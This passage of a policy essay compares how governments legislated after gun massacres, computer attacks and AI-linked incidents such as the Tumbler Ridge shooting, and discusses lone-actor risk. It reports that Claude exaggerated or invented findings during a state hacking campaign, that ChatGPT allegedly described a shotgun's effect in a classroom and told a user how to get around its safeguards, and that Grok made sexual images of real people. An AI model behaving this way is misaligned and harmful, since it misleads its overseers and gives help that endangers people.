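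The constitutional right to own a gun explains less than people often assume. The Supreme Court did not rule that the Second Amendment protects an individual's right to own one until 2008, near the end of the period that Luca and colleagues studied, and states under the same amendment moved in opposite directions. The amendment probably does rule out some of Australia's measures, such as refusing to accept self-defence as a reason for owning a gun. The Senate's rules also matter. After a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012, a proposal for wider background checks won 54 of 100 Senate votes but failed because it needed 60.

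Gun owners were organised in all three countries, and they have since challenged the laws. New Zealand's firearms minister, Nicole McKee, is a former spokesperson for gun owners who entered politics to fight the 2019 changes. Parliament passed her replacement for the whole Arms Act in July 2026. But RNZ's *What the government's firearms act reform proposals will change* (2025) had reported that the semi-automatic ban and the register would stay, because McKee's larger coalition partner would not loosen the ban. The notable changes listed in the New Zealand Government's *Better firearm laws locked and loaded* (2026) do not include any loosening of the ban.

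Australia's latest gun law looks less secure. On 14 December 2025 a father and son killed 15 people at a Jewish festival at Bondi Beach in Sydney. Ten days later New South Wales passed a law limiting recreational shooters to four guns each, and farmers and sports shooters to ten. The upper house approved it by 18 votes to eight (Jose, *Australian state passes tougher gun anti terror laws after Bondi Beach shooting*, 2025). The opposition Liberals supported the law (Capital Brief, *Minns defends new guns and protest laws after marathon debate*, 2025). But by September 2026 they were promising to freeze the buyback and scrap the limits for farmers and competition shooters who could show a need, according to AAP's *Gun debate fires up with reload on buyback pushback* (2026). The same article quoted the leader of the rural Nationals as saying that several states were refusing to join the national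 buyback.

New South Wales began its own buyback that November. Australians now own more guns than before Port Arthur, according to The Point's *NSW to reduce gun numbers with buyback* (2026), although the population has also grown by about half. Australia's gun law, one of the strictest in the world, had a more lasting effect on the types of guns people owned than on the number.

### The Morris worm

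On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. He seems to have wanted it to spread quietly, but it copied itself so often that machines at universities and laboratories slowed to a halt. The usual estimate is that it infected about 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then connected, though that figure began as a guess. The case only partly fits the definition of misuse, because Morris released the program on purpose but probably didn't intend the damage.

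Prosecutors used an existing law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, and a jury convicted Morris in 1990. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. Within weeks of the attack, the Pentagon's research agency set up a Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University. The team collected reports of security flaws and warned the people who ran the machines, but it had no power to make anyone fix the flaws.

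Congress widened the computer crime law in 1994 to deal better with people who spread harmful programs. The change imposed no requirements on the companies and universities whose software contained the flaws that Morris used. The internet had about 56,000 host computers in the month before the worm and more than 1.1 million four years later.

A stricter response would have been hard to justify in 1988. Nobody had died, most people had never used the internet, and its users were mainly researchers who could repair it themselves. Later attacks did far more damage, but broad legal duties for software makers took decades. The European Union adopted such duties in its Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 and gave companies until December 2027 to meet most of them.

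Even an attack by a foreign state led the United States to tighten its rules only briefly. American officials revealed in 2024 that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several phone companies and reached systems the companies used for court-ordered wiretaps. In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that phone companies had a legal duty to secure their networks. Control of the commission then passed from Democrats to Republicans, and in November 2025 it withdrew the ruling, arguing that the previous commission had misread the law and that voluntary cooperation worked better.

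### The locked phone

On 2 December 2015 Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife, Tashfeen Malik, shot dead 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and police killed them the same day. The FBI recovered Farook's work iPhone but could not unlock it. In February 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would disable the phone's protections against repeated passcode guesses. Apple refused, arguing that the software would endanger all its customers once it existed and that other governments would demand it too.

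The FBI seemed to have a strong position. The attack was recent, the killers were known, and a Pew poll found that 51% of Americans wanted Apple to unlock the phone and 38% did not. But the day before the court hearing, the government said an outside party had offered a way in. It withdrew the case a week later, so no court settled whether it could compel Apple to help. Senators Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein circulated a draft bill to make companies decrypt data when a court ordered it, but never formally introduced it. By the end of the year, a bipartisan House group had concluded that weakening encryption would harm the national interest.

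Unlike gun control, weakening encryption to allow access would have exposed everyone who used it, including banks, soldiers and the government itself. By Anderljung and Hazell's measure, the rule was badly targeted because it would have reduced the security of legitimate users about as much as that of criminals. Encryption was also spreading, and eight days after the government dropped its case, WhatsApp finished extending end-to-end encryption, which stops even the company from reading messages, to all of its billion users.

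The same attack did lead to stricter gun laws in one place, California, where Democrats held power and passed a package of new limits within seven months. The US Senate rejected two gun control proposals the day after the shooting.

Other governments gave themselves the powers the FBI had wanted, Britain in 2016 and Australia in 2018. Britain used them in early 2025, when it secretly ordered Apple to provide access to customers' encrypted backups. In response, Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British users. That August the American intelligence chief announced that Britain had dropped its demand, but in October newspapers reported a new order covering only British users. But France's National Assembly voted down a clause in March 2025 that would have forced messaging services to give investigators access.

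The Chinese hacking of phone companies pushed American policy towards encryption. In December 2024 federal cybersecurity officials advised senior government and political figures to use end-to-end encrypted messaging as a defence against spies. Earlier officials had treated encryption as an obstacle to catching terrorists.

### The person, the tool and its maker

The kind of law that followed each of these attacks depended largely on whether people blamed the attacker, the technology used or the company that made it.

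Blaming the person leads to prosecutions, longer sentences, background checks and more surveillance. The response to the Morris worm mostly took this form. Australia's gun lobby wanted the same after Port Arthur, arguing that the authorities had failed to recognise and control Bryant beforehand. Legislators who blame only the person may also make it easier for other people to arm themselves, as they did in Texas.

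Blaming the tool leads to bans, licences and buybacks. Howard took this view, writing that "nothing trumps easy access to a gun". The political drawback is that lawful users feel accused. In New Zealand Government's *Licenced firearm owners heard with improvements to Arms Bill* (2026), McKee complained that the earlier changes had treated licensed owners "as villains". That sense of injustice helps sustain opposition for years after other people have lost interest.

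Blaming the maker leads to lawsuits, safety duties and fines, or to a law that protects the maker from them. In 2004, families of people killed by two snipers around Washington in 2002 won $2.5 million from the rifle's manufacturer and the shop that supplied it. Congress barred most such lawsuits against the gun industry in 2005. Families of the Sandy Hook victims used an exception for unlawful marketing to sue Remington, which made the rifle used in that shooting, and reached a $73 million settlement with its insurers in 2022.

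One attack can produce all three kinds of blame. The Christchurch killer broadcast his attack live on Facebook. New Zealand prosecuted him and banned the guns. Twenty days after the attack, Australia, his home country, passed a law under which internet companies could be fined up to a tenth of their annual turnover for failing to remove such videos quickly. AP's *Australia's Parliament passes anti-hate speech and gun laws proposed after Sydney attack* (2026) reports that after the Bondi attack, Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, told Parliament it had to deal with both "the motivation" and "the method". Parliament passed separate laws on hate groups and on guns.

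After the station attack, blaming the killer would lead to the fifteen-year sentence for misusing a chatbot, and blaming the chatbot might lead to compulsory filters or identity checks. Only blaming the developer would be likely to affect how the next model is trained. But a commercial chatbot is harder to separate from its maker than a rifle is, because a gun company can't see how a rifle is used after a shop sells it, whereas an AI company could have read the killer's messages. An open-weight model is more like the rifle, since its developer can't see how it is used once people run it on their own computers.

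## What governments have done after AI-linked attacks

In June 2025, OpenAI employees read messages in which a Canadian teenager repeatedly described gun violence to ChatGPT. The company closed her account but did not tell the police. Eight months later, she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Her attack seems to have caused more political activity over AI than any other attack, though it had not led to a law by early December 2026.

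The table also includes two cases that were not attacks. In one, large numbers of people used the chatbot Grok to make sexual images of others. In the other, an AI model's hacking ability alarmed officials, though there was no known attack.

| Case | Who was responsible | Time to a law | What it limited | Did it last? | AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red Fort bombing, India, November 2025 | A cell that investigators link to jihadist groups | No AI law | Nothing on AI | Not applicable | No sign of a slowdown |
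| Boko Haram's use of AI, Nigeria | An insurgent group | No AI law | Nothing on AI | Not applicable | No sign of a slowdown |
| Espionage using Claude, disclosed November 2025 | A Chinese state group, according to Anthropic | No AI law | Nothing | Not applicable | The US loosened limits on chip exports to China |
| Breach of Mexican agencies, 2025–26 | An unidentified hacker | No AI law | Nothing on AI | Not applicable | No sign of a slowdown |
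| Grok images, January 2026 | Very many users | About a month (Britain) | Making intimate images without consent | Yes, so far | Grok's maker raised $20 billion that month |
| Tumbler Ridge shooting, Canada, February 2026 | One teenager | A bill after 120 days, not yet law | Would make chatbot companies reduce risks | Too early to tell | No sign of a slowdown |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Nobody | An executive order after about two months | Release of the strongest models | Partly; withdrawn models returned after 19 days | Stronger models followed |

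### The account that OpenAI closed

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge. The victims included five students and an educational assistant at the town's secondary school. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) puts the number of injured at 27.

When OpenAI's systems flagged her account the previous June, employees debated whether to call the police. The company decided her messages did not show a credible and imminent plan to hurt anyone, so it closed the account without calling them. Q107's *B.C. government pursues legal action against OpenAI after Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* reports that the company found a second account linked to her after the shooting.

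Newspapers revealed the closed account within two weeks of the killings. Federal ministers called in OpenAI and signalled that they might legislate. The company soon told them that it had widened its criteria for referring users to the police and would have reported Van Rootselaar under the new ones. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, published an apology that said "I am deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" (quoted in Daily Hive's *B.C. wants to sue OpenAI in aftermath of Tumbler Ridge*, 2026).

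The first result of the shooting was a promise from OpenAI, which came months before any bill and dealt directly with what had gone wrong. But OpenAI can change its criteria again whenever it likes, and its promise doesn't cover its competitors. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, thinks the case shows the risk of letting AI companies regulate themselves when the law could require them to report violent threats, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

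Police had missed warnings too. They had visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns, and had once taken guns away and later returned them. Canadians could have directed most of their anger at the police, the health service or the gun laws. They probably directed it at OpenAI partly because it was a rich foreign company whose own staff had discussed calling the police.

### What ChatGPT is alleged to have done

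The shooting was an AI-enabled attack, as defined here, only if ChatGPT gave the shooter material help, which is still in dispute. A company's failure to report her does not by itself show that it helped her.

Cia Edmonds, whose 12-year-old daughter was shot three times and critically wounded, filed the first lawsuit in March. Her suit alleged that ChatGPT had provided "information, guidance and assistance" for such an attack, according to The Canadian Press' *Tumbler Ridge MP backs mother’s lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The public had few details until late September, when the magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had vividly described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom and had advised Van Rootselaar on how to get around its safeguards. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) noted that the magazine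 did not describe its sources.

OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. It says the chatbot refused the user's requests over 1,800 times and urged her to seek professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). Those figures suggest that the safeguards often worked, but they also make the company's silence harder to defend, because so many refusals surely warranted a closer look at the user.

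OpenAI also denies that its updates in autumn 2025 made violent material easier to get. It says Van Rootselaar complained about the new version, said she would use other AI tools, and then cut her ChatGPT use by more than 90% (reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警*, 2026). If that is right, ChatGPT's records may not include everything she learned from AI.

On 3 December a federal judge in California, Jacqueline Scott Corley, rejected OpenAI's request to keep the conversations secret and ordered their release five days later. *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that tactical advice and guidance on making weapons will stay sealed, as the plaintiffs had asked. This is a sensible precaution, but it means the public won't see the passages that would best show whether ChatGPT materially helped.

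In the station example, police had the whole chat log within a week. In the Tumbler Ridge case, it took a court order and nearly ten months to make most of the shooter's chat history public. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that OpenAI had refused to give it to British Columbia's government.

Politicians acted despite the slow attribution. Ministers demanded changes in February and introduced a bill in June, three months before Mother Jones published its allegations. They seem to have reacted mainly to OpenAI's admitted failure to warn anyone, and much less to any help ChatGPT gave.

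### What Bill C-34 would bind

On 10 June 2026, four months after the shooting, the Canadian government introduced the Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34). Most of it concerns social media. The bill would bar children under 16 from having accounts unless a service showed that it had enough safeguards to be exempt. It would also create a Digital Safety Commission that could audit companies, order them to comply and fine them.

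The chatbot rules are shorter. According to a Government of Canada news release (2026), certain chatbot services would have to reduce the risk that their chatbots behave harmfully or communicate harmful content, including material that incites violence or promotes terrorism. They would also have to be transparent about their thresholds for reporting users in a crisis. Like social media services, they would have to protect children, and they would have to publish plans explaining how they met their obligations.

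Of the five kinds of rule described earlier, this is mostly a rule on access, with some duties for developers. The government's description includes no limits on a company's computing power, its training data or the capability of its next model. The duties apply to services, so they presumably wouldn't cover someone who runs an open-weight model at home.

The part about reporting thresholds is weaker than it first sounds. After the shooting, British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, asked for "consistent, Canada-wide standards for all AI companies", including clear thresholds for reporting credible risks (Government of British Columbia, 2026). The federal release asks companies to be open about their own thresholds. On that description, a company could publish a threshold as high as the one OpenAI used in June 2025 and still comply. Another summary, the Government of Canada's *Bill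 C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, says companies must "implement emergency measures in crisis situations", which might require more.

In The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026), Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who founded a Canadian group that campaigns on AI safety, called Canada's AI bill "an important first step" whose effectiveness will depend on details that haven't been written yet. The law professor Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, criticises the government for leaving dozens of key issues to later regulations. One member of Parliament defended this by claiming that a bill that settled everything would run to 1,500 pages.

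The bill is not yet law. The House of Commons debated it in October and sent it to the heritage committee, which began hearings in mid-November. As of 5 December, one day of public testimony remained, and the committee was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so the bill will probably pass.

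Even then, the chatbot duties could take a long time to have any effect. Geist quotes an opposition member who told the House that, by the government's estimates, the new regulator would need 12 to 18 months or more to get going. If the bill passed in spring 2027, the regulator might issue its first rules in 2028, more than two years after the shooting, compared with 26 days for New Zealand's ban on most semi-automatic guns.

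### Did the shooting cause the bill?

The Canadian government had been working on online harms since at least 2021. An earlier bill, the Online Harms Act of 2024, died when the prime minister ended the parliamentary session in January 2025. The news release for Bill C-34 cites reasons such as cyberbullying, self-harm and a 347% rise since 2014 in police reports of online child sexual exploitation, but does not mention Tumbler Ridge. So Canada would very likely have had a similar bill without the shooting.

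The earlier bill, however, had no separate framework for chatbots. In *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*, the blogger arcanistzed thinks the shooting had a major influence on the chatbot rules, but also points to wider worries about chatbots that flatter their users. The government's expert group on online safety met again from March to May 2026, just after the shooting, to advise on new issues. Marc Miller, the minister responsible, cited "what we've seen in Tumbler Ridge" when he defended the bill before the committee.

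This looks like Kingdon's account of how people attach a problem to a proposal already in circulation. The shooting probably strengthened the chatbot part of a bill that was coming anyway. That would also explain why the bill is mainly about teenagers on social media, even though politicians now associate it with a massacre.

### Lawsuits and the criminal law

British Columbia can't change criminal law, which is a federal matter in Canada, so it sued OpenAI in California. The province hired lawyers in July and announced the lawsuit on 21 September. Teachers, students and a principal who were at the school had already filed lawsuits in California on 2 September. They alleged that OpenAI made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026).

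Their main difficulty is that people generally have no legal duty to stop strangers from committing crimes. California's Supreme Court recognised an exception in 1976, ruling that a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. OpenAI argues that it has no such duty. It isn't anyone's therapist, and a threat against a school may not identify a particular victim. But unlike most therapists, OpenAI had a written record of everything its user had told it, and its staff had already met to discuss whether to call the police.

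If the plaintiffs win, they could change the behaviour of AI companies more than Bill C-34 would. Large damages would give every company that sells chatbots in the United States a reason to read more conversations and report more users, even without a new law. AI companies might well ask Congress for the kind of protection from lawsuits that gun makers have.

Sharma also wants criminal law to apply more clearly to AI companies. The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026) reported her request on 25 September, the day after she said the Mother Jones article had shocked her. The federal justice minister's office replied that criminal law is already "technology-neutral". Robert Diab, a law professor, agreed that existing offences together with Bill C-34 would be enough, because the bill would create duties that prosecutors and courts could point to. Prime Minister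 Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety that session, but The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether he meant Bill C-34 or something new.

These exchanges took place more than seven months after the shooting, when Downs would have expected interest to be fading. A magazine revived it by reporting new facts. The release of the chat records may revive it again in the weeks before the committee considers its amendments.

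Like British Columbia, Florida has relied on existing laws to respond to a shooting, in this case one that killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. The accused gunman allegedly asked ChatGPT for advice. In June 2026 Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI, and its attorney general is also conducting a criminal investigation of the company over the shooting. OpenAI again says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

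### Privacy on both sides

Many objections to Bill C-34 concern privacy, but most of these are not about chatbots. To keep children under 16 off social media, services would have to check every user's age. MediaPolicy.ca expects most adults to pass based on their search and posting history, while people close to 16 would need photo identification or a face scan. Geist argues that millions of Canadians might have to prove their age to services that are later exempted, because the age limit would apply before the regulator had approved any exemptions.

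Department of Justice Canada's review of the bill's effect on constitutional rights, *Bill C-34* (2026), lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable searches among the rights the bill engages. According to MediaPolicy.ca, a court could strike down a blanket age limit, as one did in France. A dispute over teenagers' accounts could therefore delay the chatbot rules, which have attracted less opposition.

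British Columbia's privacy commissioner has used privacy law against OpenAI. The office asked the company in February how its products had responded to Van Rootselaar, opened an investigation in June after getting no answer, and ordered OpenAI in September to hand over documents. OpenAI has challenged the order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026). In California, the company cited privacy as a reason to keep the conversations sealed, but did not persuade the judge.

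The harder privacy problem is how readily companies should report their users. In a hypothetical example, ten million Canadians use a chatbot and one of them is planning a massacre. The company's reviewers report that person, but they also wrongly report one in every ten thousand of the others. Police then receive about a thousand reports about harmless people and one about a real threat. A higher threshold for reporting would spare most of the harmless people, many of whom would be novelists or depressed teenagers. It would also increase the chance that nobody reports the real threat, as happened in June 2025.

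### Attacks that led to less

On 10 November 2025 a car exploded near the Red Fort in Delhi and killed more than a dozen people. Investigators blamed a cell that included several doctors and linked it to jihadist groups. The cell allegedly used an AI chatbot, but it seems to have played only a minor part in the plot. Police had recently seized nearly three tonnes of bomb-making material from the same network, which was more alarming than the alleged use of a chatbot.

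India responded mostly with police work and controls on materials. Delhi's lieutenant governor told the police to ensure that digital records were kept of who bought and sold large amounts of ammonium nitrate, the fertiliser used in the Oklahoma City bomb. In AI guidelines published five days before the explosion, the national government saw no need for a separate AI law, and it kept to that position. It tightened its internet rules in February 2026 to require labels on AI-generated media, but it had published the draft in October, before the bombing.

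Boko Haram, a jihadist group that has fought the Nigerian state since 2009, has reportedly used AI too. Little public evidence shows how much this adds to what its fighters could already do. Nigeria's main response to the group is military. Its legislature has considered rules on AI as part of a wider digital economy bill, but the bill came out of economic policy, not the insurgency.

Nobody died in the clearest case of AI giving attackers material help. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its AI model, Claude, to try to hack into about thirty organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions, but it also reported that Claude sometimes exaggerated or invented its findings.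 China denied involvement.

American legislators asked questions, and an Anthropic researcher testified at a House hearing in December, but no law on AI models seems to have followed. Within a month of the disclosure, American policy moved toward less regulation, though not in response to the espionage. On 8 December President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell more powerful AI chips to China, and three days later he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws on AI.

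In February 2026 the security company Gambit reported that a hacker had used Claude to steal about 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican government bodies, including taxpayer and voter records. Anthropic closed the accounts involved. Several of the Mexican agencies said they had found no breach, which made it awkward for the government to demand a law against such breaches. Officials could also treat the theft as covered by the national cybersecurity plan Mexico had published in December 2025.

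Two American attacks in 2025 also involved chatbots. Police said that a soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel in January had consulted ChatGPT. The FBI said that a man who bombed a fertility clinic in California in May had used an AI chat program. Each attacker killed only himself. Neither attack led to a federal law on AI, and most people have probably forgotten that AI was involved.

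### Many small abuses

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X found that its chatbot, Grok, would edit photographs of real people to remove their clothes. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, of which about 23,000 seemed to show children. Most of the people who asked for them acted alone, and no single request would have made the news. Campaigners had already complained in 2025 that Grok would make sexual images.

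Governments acted much faster on Grok than they did after any of the AI-linked attacks. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked it within days, followed by the Philippines. Britain's media regulator opened an investigation on 12 January, and the European Commission opened one two weeks later. All three Asian countries lifted their blocks within weeks, after X promised better safeguards.

New legal limits also followed quickly, because lawmakers had already written several of them. In June 2025, Britain's Parliament made it a crime to create intimate images of adults without their consent, and ministers brought the offence into force in early February. The US Senate passed a bill on 13 January that would let victims sue, having already passed a version in 2024.

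In May EU negotiators agreed to ban AI tools that make such images. The same agreement postponed the EU's main rules on high-risk AI systems, a delay that governments and companies had been requesting since long before the scandal.

None of this visibly harmed Grok's maker, xAI, which announced on 6 January that it had raised $20 billion. On the day the British regulator opened its investigation, the US defence secretary said the Pentagon would start using Grok.

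### A model that alarmed officials

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, citing a leap in its ability to hack. It gave the model to selected organisations to find and fix flaws in their own software. Epoch AI, a research group, later judged that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but that its practical gain in finding them was unclear. Within days of the announcement, the US Treasury secretary and the head of the Federal Reserve had discussed the danger with the heads of large banks.

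An executive order in June called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement. On 9 June Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The result is a licensing system in practice, according to an analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law.

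So the United States imposed a harsher limit on an AI company after a demonstration of ability than after any of the attacks. The limit applied only to release, so Anthropic could presumably keep training new models while the old ones were unavailable.

The reasons are only partly clear. Anthropic said it was worried about hacking. Export controls exist to protect national security and foreign policy, so the Commerce Department's decision to use them suggests it was worried about who abroad might use the models. But The Information reported that in November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, which makes its reasoning hard to check.

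Part of the severity in June may also have come from an earlier dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. In February the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. But OpenAI had to hold back a model too, so hostility to Anthropic can't fully explain the severity.

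### Which features went with a response

| Case | Local victims | AI company in the spotlight | Company missed a warning | Law, draft or power ready | Official action on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Bill and lawsuit |
| Florida State University | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Lawsuit and criminal investigation |
| Red Fort | Yes | No | None known | Partly | None specific to the attack |
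| Espionage using Claude | Few named | Yes | No, it reported the attack | No | A hearing |
| Mexican agencies | Disputed | Briefly | None known | Partly | None specific to the breach |
| Grok images | Yes, very many | Yes | Yes | Yes | Blocks, investigations and new offences |
| Claude Mythos Preview | No | Yes | No | Yes | Executive order and forced withdrawal |

Local victims clearly make government action more likely, since they can campaign, sue and appear on television. But the Red Fort bombing had local victims and led to no AI law, and Mythos led to a forced withdrawal without any. Public attention on a particular company seems closer to being necessary, but it isn't sufficient. People widely knew which company's model the Chinese hackers had used, and no similar government action followed.

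A missed warning seems to affect whom politicians blame more than whether they act. OpenAI and X had reason to know about the danger beforehand, and politicians blamed both companies. Anthropic itself found the espionage campaign, closed the accounts and told the victims, and legislators invited it to explain. If that pattern holds, companies have a good reason to look for misuse and report it early.

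The speed of the response depended mostly on whether officials already had a power or a draft they could use. The Commerce Department, the Indonesian government and the British regulator acted within days because they didn't need a new law. Canada had most of a bill, but little of it dealt with chatbots, and its response has taken much longer. This fits Kingdon's finding about ready proposals. But having a power doesn't guarantee that a government will use it. India has broad powers to block apps and used them against TikTok in 2020, but it did not use them against any chatbot after the Red Fort bombing.

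Seven cases are too few to support a firm rule, and it is easier to recognise a power as "ready" after someone has used it. The countries also differ in wealth, regulatory strength and English-language press coverage, so some responses in India, Nigeria and Mexico may have gone unnoticed abroad.

The kind of culprit may also affect how governments respond. When a state, an insurgent group or a terrorist cell was responsible, governments had an enemy to fight. The Tumbler Ridge killer had acted alone and was dead, but OpenAI could still be held accountable for what it had known.

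## Why lone individuals may matter more than groups and states

The man at the railway station wanted to kill as many people as he could, but he had no training and killed sixty. A virologist with the same wish might kill far more. The case for worrying about lone individuals starts with why so few people seem to have had both that wish and a virologist's training.

### Those who can and those who want to

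Only a small share of people could make a given chemical or biological weapon, and few people want to kill large numbers of strangers. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, points out that even fewer people are in both groups. If a future AI model could give advice as good as a human expert's, a would-be killer would no longer need the expertise himself. (Karnofsky disclosed that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial interest, through her, in both Anthropic and OpenAI.)

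In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suspects that the ability and the motive to kill many people may be negatively correlated. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate that took years to earn, a promising career, a disciplined temperament and a lot to lose. A typical mass killer has none of these, so AI would give the ability to someone who lacks the scientist's reasons to hold back.

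There have been exceptions. Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor, mailed and planted homemade bombs for seventeen years, and Bruce Ivins mailed anthrax, if the FBI was right. Both worked alone, and investigators took years to identify them.

The idea predates chatbots. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy warned of "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals", a passage that Amodei quotes. Benjamin Wittes and Gabriella Blum similarly argued in *The Future of Violence* (2015) that states used to hold most of the means of mass violence, but technology is spreading those means so widely that almost anyone could attack almost anyone else, even from another continent. They add that technology also spreads the means of defence, so companies and private citizens now do work that governments once did. For example, Anthropic found and stopped the espionage campaign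 that used Claude.

### The vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes this reasoning to its extreme in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that, by default, devastates the civilisation that invents it.

In a thought experiment he calls "easy nukes", Bostrom imagines that physics had turned out differently and anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home from common materials. Governments could hardly ban the materials, and they couldn't monitor every home. Sooner or later somebody would destroy a city, and other people would go on to destroy more.

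Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. In the semi-anarchic default condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose. The world also has no dependable way to solve problems that need every country's cooperation. And people's motives vary so much that for any action, however self-defeating, there is "some residual fraction of humans who would choose to take that action".

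Bostrom suggests the urn may contain a black ball, but he doesn't claim to know that it does. He also considers vulnerabilities that don't involve lone killers, such as weapons that would give a decisive advantage to whichever state struck first, and profitable activities whose side effects would ruin everyone.

His remedy is unattractive because stabilising a vulnerable world would require far more preventive policing and global governance. In the case of easy nukes, that would mean watching nearly everybody. Disliking this conclusion gives people a reason to hope the premise is wrong, but it isn't evidence against the premise.

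Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who works on preventing pandemics, wrote in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) that if trends continued, within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people would have access to the information they needed to cause a new pandemic single-handedly. He also argued on a podcast from the careers charity 80,000 Hours that people who want to destroy humanity are more common than most of us think.

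### When one optimist is enough

Individuals can cause a disaster without malice. In a 2016 paper, the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named a related problem the unilateralist's curse. Suppose several scientists have each made the same dangerous discovery and must each decide whether to publish it. They all mean well, and each honestly estimates the good and the harm. But any one of them can publish alone, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic scientist and hardly at all on the average view.

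If publishing would do more harm than good, and each scientist independently has a 10% chance of wrongly believing otherwise, the chance that somebody publishes is 10% with one scientist, 41% with five and 88% with twenty. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg therefore recommend that people in this position give some weight to what the others have decided, even when they feel sure of their own judgement.

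He Jiankui is a fairly good example of the unilateralist's curse. Many scientists could have edited human embryos and implanted them, as he did, but nearly all of them thought it would be wrong. The curse may also affect AI developers. If twenty companies could each release a dangerous open-weight model and nineteen decided against it, the twentieth could still release one, and nobody could take it back.

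### Harder to deter, infiltrate and detect

A state that attacks another can expect retaliation against its territory, its economy and its leaders. Even states that sponsor terrorists generally prefer limited operations they can deny, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Such states may hesitate to give a group advanced AI because the group could develop abilities they don't want it to have.

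Terrorist groups are harder to threaten than states, but most want to win over supporters, or at least avoid killing them. CSIS points out that even the Islamic State would not want an epidemic to sicken large numbers of its own sympathisers. An individual who has no cause or followers and expects to die in the attack has much less to lose. The FBI now uses the term "nihilistic violent extremists" for people who hate society at large and want to cause its collapse.

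Groups are also more likely to be discovered. Suppose each member of a plot independently has a 5% chance of exposing it in a given year, for example by talking to an informer or making a careless phone call. A lone plotter then has a 5% chance of discovery that year, while a group of twenty has a 64% chance. Larger conspiracies are therefore easier to catch, whereas the chance that someone attacks alone rises with the number of people able to do so.

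Lone attackers are less secretive than this suggests, though. Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert (2014) studied 119 lone-actor terrorists and found that in almost two-thirds of cases, the attacker had told family or friends that they intended to commit terrorism. Larry Wayne Harris made his supplier suspicious during a phone call.

A chatbot could make lone attackers harder or easier to catch. Someone who once needed an accomplice might now ask a chatbot instead, and the police would lose a possible informer. But the company that runs the chatbot could report the user to the police, which OpenAI failed to do before the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

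Police will have AI too. CSIS expects it to help them find suspicious purchases, connect scattered records and pick out threatening posts, but warns that it will also flag innocent people. These systems would probably work better against an amateur who talks about his plans than against somebody like Ivins, whose job gave him a legitimate reason to handle anthrax.

### The arithmetic

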